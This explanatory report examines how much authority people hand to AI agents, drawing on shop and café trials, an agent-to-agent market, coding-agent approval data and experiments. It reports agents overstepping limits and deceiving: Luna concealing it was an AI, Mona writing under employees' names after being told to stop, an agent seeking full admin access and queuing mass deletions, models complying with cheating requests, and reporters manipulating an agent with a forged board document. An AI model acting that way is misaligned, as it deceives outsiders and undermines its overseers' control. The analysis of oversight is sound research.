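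People had to step in several times. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, an employee convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and then suggested changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius seems to have confused choosing a name with choosing a chief executive, and announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected to the job. The organisers had to give the role to Cash, as they had already planned.

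Anthropic then let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test the shop in their newsroom. They manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At one point they forged a document in which the company's board suspended Cash's powers of approval, and Cash accepted it. Anthropic is reporting on its own model, but it has little reason to exaggerate these failures. Its claims of improvement deserve more caution, partly because its employees had by then grown tired of pestering Claudius for deals.

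### A boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs next opened a real shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco on 10 April 2026, with an agent called Luna, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article based on reporting by *The New York Times*, says that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 into an account and gave the agent a debit card. The lease committed the company to $270,000 in rent, far more than Luna could spend.

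Luna advertised jobs, interviewed candidates and hired two sales assistants at $22 to $24 an hour. It found painters online, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. It also kept ordering candles, and it bought 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet, then put them on sale. Mistakes in the staff rota closed the shop for several days.

Accounts of the shop's finances conflict. In ABC7 News' *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, Backlund said Luna was already making a profit. A Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, puts the loss at about $13,000. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months and that the founders called this unlikely. In September, a visitor from the news site SFGate found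 the shop empty of customers and losing money fast.

In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. In *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Stan (2026) reports that the agent had to be reminded of the policy it had written. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs, and concedes that his article helps it do so. If he is right, the company gains from the publicity even when the shop loses money. An ordinary owner, without that benefit, would probably have taken the debit card back much sooner.

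The Stockholm café opened in mid-April under Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports sales of 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700, in the first two weeks. Some of the café's income came from people interested in the experiment, including a startup that paid 3,000 kronor to have a pastry named after it for three months. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It also missed its main wholesaler's ordering deadline five times and had to buy expensive emergency supplies.

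By early May the café had spent most of its money. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports sales of more than $5,700 since it opened, with less than $5,000 of the original budget left. Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A staff member believed the company wanted to compare how the two models ran the business, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026).

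### A market in which agents did all the bargaining

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents represented both buyers and sellers, whereas the agents in the shops dealt with people. For one week in December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude buy and sell their belongings. Each had $100 to spend and explained in an interview of less than ten minutes what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack without consulting the employees or asking them to approve deals. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought a man a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

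Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, only one of which counted. Every agent in that copy and one other ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. This random assignment let Anthropic compare how the same person did with each model.

Employees with Opus completed about two more deals on average than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, on a mean price of about $20. The same owner's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Employees took part in about five deals each, so the price differences add up to roughly $14 per person. Anthropic notes that this may overstate the effect of better bargaining, because Opus agents may also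 have found better opportunities.

The employees didn't notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Such gaps are therefore more likely to push high-volume sellers towards the best available agent than people who trade occasionally. A business that sells 1,000 items a month would gain $2,680 from an extra $2.68 on each, and would see it in its accounts. Someone who sells one bicycle has nothing to compare the price with and may go on using the weaker agent. They also couldn't easily make up the difference with better instructions, because telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold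 or at what price, once Anthropic allowed for sellers' asking prices.

Part of the advantage depends on the other side having a weaker agent. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers but $18.63 from Opus buyers. These averages aren't adjusted for differences in the goods sold, but they suggest that buyers would have reason to upgrade when sellers do. Project Deal provides no evidence on whether people would also be pushed to check their agents less, because none of its markets let the employees approve deals. Anthropic says it doesn't recommend using agents this way in the real world.

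The volunteers were Anthropic employees who chose to take part, so the 46% who would pay for such a service are weaker evidence of demand. Anthropic also sells both models and charges more for Opus, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to repeat the comparison.

### What the people behind the agents supplied

| What the agent needed | Project Vend | Andon Market | Andon's café | Project Deal |
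|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone to answer for its acts | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | The employees, who had Anthropic's promise that the trades would go ahead |
| Money | A starting balance | $100,000 and a debit card | A starting budget | $100 for each employee |
| Premises | Anthropic's offices | A shop leased by Andon Labs | A café leased by Andon Labs | Anthropic's Slack |
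| Goods | Andon Labs as wholesaler in the first phase | Outside suppliers | Outside suppliers | The employees' belongings |
| An employer for the staff | Andon Labs, for restocking | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Not needed |
| Physical work | Andon Labs and office staff | Sales assistants | Baristas | The employees |
| Approval of purchases | A person, in the second phase | Andon Labs, for significant purchases | Not reported | None |
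| Help with mistakes | Employees stopped an illegal contract and removed a false chief executive | Andon's team discussed staffing with the agent, which then changed it | Baristas pointed out orders they couldn't use | None during the week |

Petersson describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers, according to Fortune (2026). He also said that Luna had full autonomy apart from signing the lease. But Moneywise, which quotes that remark, adds that his company, Andon Labs, still approves significant purchases. Andon Labs also obtained the shop's permits and legally employs the staff, bzh.life reports. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the pay.

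Some of what people lent the agents took little time. Somebody signed a lease and transferred the money once, much as a customer approves a mandate. The rest was work that no mandate provides, and it continued for as long as the shop was open. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes an employee greeting customers and restocking the shelves. Other people had to notice that a contract was illegal, or that a café without a stove had no use for 120 eggs.

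An agent's ability to act for others depends on the person or company lending it authority as well as on the model. When someone reported thefts from the office fridge, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee told Claudius it wasn't authorised to hire anyone. Luna's job offers led to real jobs because Andon Labs had agreed to be the employer.

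Over about a year, Andon Labs went from standing in for the wholesaler to giving an agent a debit card and letting it hire and dismiss people. It approved every purchase in Project Vend, but only the significant ones in its own shop. These changes look like both parts of the erosion claim, but competition explains them poorly. Andon Labs hands shops to agents to find out what goes wrong, and there is no sign that it was trying to keep up with other boutiques.

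### Refusals and bad decisions

Nearly all the reported failures came from the agents' poor judgement or poor memory. Claudius chose to sell tungsten at a loss. Mona ordered too late from a wholesaler that was willing to deliver. The made-up payment account was also an error, since the shop had a real one. If the sceptic's argument held in practice, banks, landlords, suppliers and officials should have refused to deal with these agents.

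This supports the reply, though the trials were an easy test. People had signed the leases and funded the businesses, so no landlord had to accept Luna as a tenant. The customers in Project Vend and all the traders in Project Deal worked for Anthropic. The sums were also small enough that few people had reason to ask who would pay if something went wrong.

Andon's agents came closest to a refusal when they dealt with strangers. Luna didn't always tell job candidates that it was an AI. When one remarked that he couldn't see its face because the camera was off, it admitted that it didn't have one. It had kept quiet when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring someone, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. Mona used an Andon Labs employee's name when it wrote to the alcohol licensing office, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster.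 After the company told it to stop, it did the same under another employee's name.

Both agents acted with their principal's authority but still expected to do worse if people knew they were software. If they were right, the record understates how often people would refuse to deal with an AI, because the agents hid what they were. Using a colleague's name also exceeded the authority Andon Labs had given. Other agents caused the same problem on a larger scale in 2026.

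*On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's voice from 13 days after the opening, mentions vendors who stopped replying. Some may have objected to dealing with an AI, but vendors also ignore small new shops with human owners.

*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account of how the agent Mona applied for an outdoor seating permit through a police website that didn't require BankID, an electronic identity check widely used in Sweden. The police sent back the first application because it included a sketch of a street Mona had never seen. Mona revised it and got the permit. If the site had required BankID, a person would presumably have had to log in.

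Willison objects that the police and the suppliers never agreed to take part in an experiment. When Mona got an order wrong, it often sent the supplier several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel it. Willison wants a person to approve any action by such an agent that affects outsiders. Suppliers could insist on that themselves. A wholesaler might tolerate one café that orders this way, but ask for a human contact once a hundred customers do.

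## Usage records and surveys on how much authority people hand over

The best records of how much people let AI agents do come from programming. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through the company's API, and no other field accounts for more than a few per cent.

A programmer's agent rarely spends money, but like the kettle-buying agent, it acts on borrowed authority. It edits files and runs commands under the programmer's login, and her employer's systems treat what it does as her work.

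### Approving less and interrupting more

During the study period, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default to approve each action. Users could also switch on full auto-approval, which let the agent work through a task without asking. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions.

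Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, so they may not simply be giving up control as they get used to the tool. Anthropic found that users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.

Experienced users interrupted more often than new users, which suggests they were still paying attention, because it is hard to interrupt work you aren't following. New users seldom need to interrupt, since they can refuse each action before it happens. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they shift from giving permission in advance to watching and stepping in. The shop's owner could do the same by letting her agent place orders while she watches the list.

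This reading is reasonable, but the interruptions are only modest evidence for it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and that even they let about 91 in 100 turns finish without interruption. Some interruptions have little to do with oversight. In 17% of them the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more of their input. Anthropic also charts auto-approval and interruption rates separately, so the users who auto-approve may not be the ones who interrupt.

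Interrupting an agent also works better in programming than in shopping. A programmer can test code before releasing it and undo a bad edit, but a payment to the wrong supplier may be impossible to recover by the time the owner notices. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions on its API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The company acknowledges that supervision may develop differently in fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it.

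The API records also suggest that people supervise difficult work less closely. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so both figures are probably too high. Part of the gap arises because people don't want to approve each of several hundred steps.

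Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns, in which the agent worked unattended, went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase didn't jump when new models came out, so better models can't be the whole explanation. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter from mid-January, when the number of users doubled.

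### Easy approval for commands, resistance to plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work.

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click by reflex. They may well do so, but most commands are probably harmless, so careful readers would approve nearly all of them too. The comparison with plans is more informative, because users reject about two plans in five, which shows they are willing to refuse the agent when they care about the question and can easily understand it. A request to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system) concerns a detail, and often comes while they are busy with something else.

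Programmers may reject a plan because they caught an error or because they thought of a better idea. Either way, rejecting plans fits how people divide the work with the agent. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when to call it finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

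Experts in a task, who are best able to judge the agent's work, let it do more between messages than novices did. An expert's message set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice's. Experts give more precise instructions, so the agent can do more before it needs another one.

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without permission. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any command, and that another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as one that allows any Python program. It is unclear from the post whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those with rules. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off entirely.

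A standing rule of this kind is like a payment mandate with no budget or expiry date. Someone tired of approving one harmless Python script can write a rule that also allows every later script, including one that deletes her files.

### From a person's click to an automated check

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a classifier examines each action and blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans the following week. Users can still choose manual approval.

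Whether this means less checking depends on the user. Accepting the new default removes a human check for someone who used to read every request, but adds an automated one for someone who had allowed all Python programs, because auto mode sets aside rules that broad. Anthropic argues that the classifier is at least as safe as a typical user, citing in part an experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

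The company also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the sessions. For high-stakes changes to live systems, the company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

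Anthropic is reporting on its own product from its own logs, and the figures make human approval look weak in a post that defends replacing it. The company also has a commercial interest in agents that stop less often, because they get more done. It says that business customers who adopt auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before accepting.

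### Permission hidden in a downloaded skill

An agent may also stop asking for approval because of an instruction that its user never wrote. Programmers share "skills", files of reusable instructions that an agent loads when a task needs them. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) examined 1.53 million English-language skills from public collections on the code-sharing site GitHub. It found that 5.8% contained at least one instruction that loosened human oversight, such as telling the agent to proceed without asking or to skip a safety check. A larger share, 16.9%, contained at least one that tightened oversight, such as a rule to wait for explicit approval before releasing a new version.

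About 70% of the loosening instructions applied unconditionally. Few authors limited them to automated tests, where skipping confirmation may be sensible because nobody is there to answer. Skills that used administrator rights, where a mistake could do more damage, had about 1.7 times the odds of containing a loosening instruction compared with other skills that had similar amounts of text about oversight. They did not have more tightening instructions to offset this.

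Sanko and Tian regard these instructions as a convenience and see no sign of an attack. Approving each package is tedious when an agent has 20 to install. But other people copy the file into settings its author never thought about. Among the families of similar skills that contain instructions loosening oversight, 2.4% account for half of all the copies, and over 90% of edited versions leave the text on oversight unchanged. It is as if the shop's owner had borrowed another shop's purchasing manual, missed the line that says orders need no sign-off, and so given up her approval without deciding to.

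The true share of skills with instructions that loosen oversight is probably higher than 5.8%, because the search software missed about four in ten such instructions in a hand-checked sample. But the study measures only the instructions. An agent may not follow them, and the user's settings may force it to ask for permission anyway.

### What programmers say about their own checking

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they grant permissions and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the share who read requests carefully is probably lower than reported.

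About three-quarters of respondents looked more closely at requests to write or delete something or to gain higher privileges, and nearly all were more willing to let an agent read files than change them. Over 60% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. So even people who click through routine requests may keep firm limits on the authority they give an agent.

Interviewees gave several reasons for checking less. One programmer said there were too many requests to go through, and stopped caring after a run of similar ones. Some relied on a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent can do little damage. Others had seen the agent do well several times. In the survey, 31.8% said reliable work led them to watch less closely. A programmer with three hours left before a deadline said, "I'm not going to read anything", and described testing the result and shipping it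 if it worked.

Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure, and that permission software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. They cite an earlier approval rate of 93% in Claude Code. If that figure and Anthropic's 97% measure the same thing, refusals have fallen from 7% to 3%. But users who set up standing permissions see fewer requests, so the mix of people and commands behind the two figures may have changed.

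One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with his refusals. The researchers recruited the sample through their contacts and social media, so its percentages are a rough guide to programmers in general.

### Larger firms use more agents, with little change in reported profits

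*The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) for the consulting firm McKinsey, draws on a survey of 1,719 people at organisations around the world in May and June. Among those from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The share of respondents who credited AI with any contribution to operating profit was also flat, at 37%.

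If the erosion claim is right, firms that delegate more should gain on those that don't, but these results give it little support so far. Smaller firms have rivals too, but as a group they haven't followed the larger ones. About one respondent in five said AI's operating costs had held back its use.

Firms can still face competitive pressure to adopt agents when profits stay flat. If every kettle shop uses an agent to cut costs and then lowers its prices to match the others, none of them makes more money, but a shop without an agent would lose customers. Firms may also adopt agents because they expect an advantage later.

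The figures for scaling are a poor measure of how much authority firms give their agents. An agent that updates internal records counts the same as one that pays suppliers, even though the second uses far more of the firm's authority. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, which is a reason for some caution about its account of what successful firms do.

### A company that set out to double its output

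In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's internal records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

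The share of pull requests that at least one colleague reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Throughout, colleagues approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything.

People reviewed more pull requests in total, even though they reviewed a smaller share. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because it had more active developers. For every 100 pull requests at the start, people reviewed 89 and left 11 unreviewed. At the later rates, reviewers as a group would handle about 211 out of 310, more than twice as many, and leave 99 unreviewed, nine times as many.

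The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Such an approval can still be careful, but the pattern suggests that reviewers had limited attention and gave most of the extra work a quick look at best.

Quality didn't get worse on the available measures. The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that the measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. With fewer people reading the code, some faults may also take longer to find. So although the company checked a smaller share of its work, its records don't show that the quality of the work called for more checking.

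Output barely changed when the officer announced the order to double it. It rose by about 12% when each developer started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. Management may have pushed people to adopt the tools, but the volume those tools produced was enough to strain the reviewers. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also suggest that growing numbers of pull requests led teams to adopt AI review, though the study can't establish cause.

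Evidence from public code collections is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for it. For "fleet operators", a group with stronger signs of automation, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. These contributors therefore already got less review than others before coding agents were in use.

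### Anthropic's agents inside Anthropic

AI companies also lend authority to their own agents. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, its staff's average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A good record is the best reason to intervene less, but Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded, so this record isn't independent evidence.

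Auto mode is now the default for Claude Code inside Anthropic, which has described some of the actions it blocked. When an employee asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. In another long session, it attempted a mass shutdown and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips. The agent needed no authority of its own to attempt this, because an employee had lent it access. In both cases, an automated check blocked the agent before it did any damage.

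### Rivalry, convenience or earned trust

A programmer may switch on auto-approval because the agent has done a hundred tasks well, because she is tired of clicking to approve each step, or because a colleague is finishing work faster. The usage log looks the same in every case. She may not be sure why she did it, and the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed often gave more than one reason.

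Convenience explains better than the other causes why loosening instructions cluster in skills that install packages. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that for work done with AI, contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. If earned trust explained lighter review, core members should have got the lightest, because they know the project best. The other contributors may have been doing easier tasks, a possibility the study leaves for future research.

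Competition is the hardest cause to identify in these records, because none of the studies compares users or firms facing strong competition with those facing little. Deadlines and orders to double output can put pressure on staff even without competition, since a government department can impose both, as Robodebt showed. A study by He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI. If enough firms opened their records, researchers could make the same before-and-after comparison of human review at firms with and without close competitors. If review fell equally fast in both groups, competition between firms would be a poor explanation for the decline.

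Competition between the companies that make agents may also lead users to hand over more authority. Anthropic's August post compares auto mode with Codex, which also has an automated reviewer. Customers who dislike interruptions can choose between the two, so both makers have reason to ask for approval less often. When a maker changes the default to require fewer approvals, many users stop approving each action at about the same time, including those who have no competitors themselves.

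## Experiments on people who approve an AI's actions or delegate to it

Usage records show how often people approve an agent's requests, but not how many of those requests they should have refused. An experimenter can plant a bad request and count how many people approve it. Experiments can also show what people ask an agent to do, and whether they would have done it themselves.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

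Anthropic's August 2026 post on auto mode reports an experiment that tested whether people would approve a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one routine permission request. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

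Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The automated check in auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The post also gives the number of cases where the testers and the check disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
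| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring the testers' approval in addition to the check would have helped very little. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, which would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. The automated check did equally well throughout. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests, some of the decline may reflect that difference rather than tiredness. Tiredness also explains few of the approvals. If everyone had refused at the early rate of 17%, about 179 testers would have refused instead of 143, and about 874 would still have approved.

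The setting may have made the testers careless, since none of their own code was at stake and they could reasonably assume that nothing in a study environment would do lasting damage. A programmer whose agent is about to delete her employer's customer records has more reason to read the request. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Real mistakes are also often harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command.

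Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. The post doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in this experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The check evidently doesn't block everything in practice, since one customer, the payroll company Gusto, reports at least one block in only about 10% of sessions. The 13.6% figure may not hold elsewhere, but the gap is wide. If real users caught dangerous commands four times as often as the testers did, they would still miss nearly half of them.

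### People who wrote their own rules

If people are poor at judging requests one by one, they might do better by setting rules beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and travel admin. The assistant attempted 18 actions, and the day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the tasks, including buying a $25 lounge pass, posting publicly that the user was travelling, and reading the user's private messages.

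Yan compared three ways of giving permission. One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven that overreached, to the participant. The third group first set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each of the four, they chose whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask first, or must never do it.

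| | Approved each action | Model referred some actions | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests they answered | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who decided on every action, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.1 to 32.1 points. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment. The result was similar among participants recruited earlier, although only 16 of them had written rules.

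Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which meant the assistant had to get their approval before acting. The rule-writers faced 245 overreaching actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 of these, and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The assistant asked about the other 199, and the rule-writers approved 133.

The approval rate of 66.8% makes the difference between the groups look larger than it is. People who had chosen "never" didn't receive the requests they were most likely to refuse, so the remaining requests went disproportionately to more permissive people. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the overall share of blocked actions includes the automatic blocks, and the rule-writers still had the lowest share.

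The broad categories help explain why so few people committed themselves. A rule against spending money would have stopped the unwanted lounge pass, but also the ride to the airport. None of the day's tasks required private information, so "never" would not have blocked any of them. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category, perhaps because they couldn't know which tasks would come up.

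It is less clear why they approved so much once the assistant asked. A request triggered by their own rule may have looked like the system working as they intended, so they felt that some screening had already happened. Yan's data aren't enough to test this, and the rule-writers didn't report feeling more in control than the other groups, all of which felt highly in control. Fatigue is a poor explanation because the people who answered the most requests approved the smallest share of the overreaching ones, though 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

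The result suggests that if the software for payment mandates lets the kitchenware shop's owner choose "ask me" instead of a fixed limit, she may choose it for everything and go back to approving 400 orders a week.

Approving overreach isn't necessarily a mistake. Yan counted an action as overreach if the tasks didn't call for it, but a principal can widen an agent's scope at any time, and some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance. Participants also approved 24 of the 56 requests to do something they had earlier said the assistant should never do. They may have had good reasons, or they may have found it easier to be firm in a questionnaire than when an assistant was waiting for an answer.

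### What a principal is willing to have done

In these experiments the agent proposed something and a person approved it. Sometimes the person wants the bad result, and the agent makes it easier to ask for. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this, most of them based on die rolls.

In the first study, 597 people each saw ten die rolls on a screen. The payment was one cent for each point reported, so honest reports earned 35 cents and ten sixes earned 60. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple program report for them, and gave it instructions in one of three ways:

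- **Rules.** They stated which number the program should report for each possible roll.
- **Examples.** They chose a set of past reports for the program to learn from. One set was honest, one was sometimes inflated, and one consisted entirely of sixes.
- **A goal.** They set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest. The figure fell to about 75% with rules, 50% with examples and 15% with the dial. In a second study, 801 people did the same task, but those offered a program could decline to use it. About half delegated, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

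A person who cheats by writing rules has to write something like "when the die shows 1, report 6", while a person using the dial only has to choose profit, and the program generates the false reports. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating morally easier, because people can benefit from it without saying what they want done.

The 15% figure overstates how dishonest people were, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating, even if it was only one notch off. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues measured how far people inflated the reports. Because the amounts were tiny, the experiment shows how the form of an instruction affects small acts of dishonesty, but not how many shop owners would defraud their customers.

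In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people didn't ask for significantly more of it from machines than from humans. In a tax experiment, though, where hiding income reduced a payment to the Red Cross, people wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average, slightly less than the 85% they wanted human agents to declare.

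The agents differed much more. When a principal asked for as much cheating as possible, human agents complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though they lost money by refusing. The language models complied about 60% of the time in the tax experiment and 95% in the die experiment. These models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. The models behind today's agents are much newer and may refuse more often. Compliance fell the most when a message explicitly forbidding false reports was added to the end of the principal's instructions. But someone has to write such a message for each task, and a principal who wants to cheat has no reason to do so.

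Management researchers use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. Tomašev and colleagues worry that AI agents have a wide one, since they comply with anything that doesn't trigger a safety filter. Suppose the shop's owner tells a clerk to reject every refund claim, valid or not. The clerk might refuse or warn a customer. That reluctance is part of the institutional constraint, although no statute or bank rule mentions it, and the owner removes it when she gives the clerk's job to software that complies. If she only tells the agent to "keep refund costs down", she has in effect turned the dial, and may never learn which valid claims it rejected.

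Delegating to an agent can therefore change which actions a principal is willing to have carried out, as well as how quickly they get done. This can happen even when there is no competition and people check just as much.

Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports this effect in a game where a group risks losing its money unless its members contribute enough to a common fund. The paper also describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people chose a human delegate to divide money for them, and tended to choose delegates who would give the least away. So people can distance themselves from an unkind act without a machine, but software makes this easier and is less likely than a person to refuse.

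### Who takes the blame

The person who turned the dial had control over the result and some distance from the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes the reverse case, in which a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. She calls this person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

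One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators turned off the emergency pumps because other readings suggested that there was too much water. News coverage blamed human error and paid much less attention to the design of the control room, or to the managers who had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

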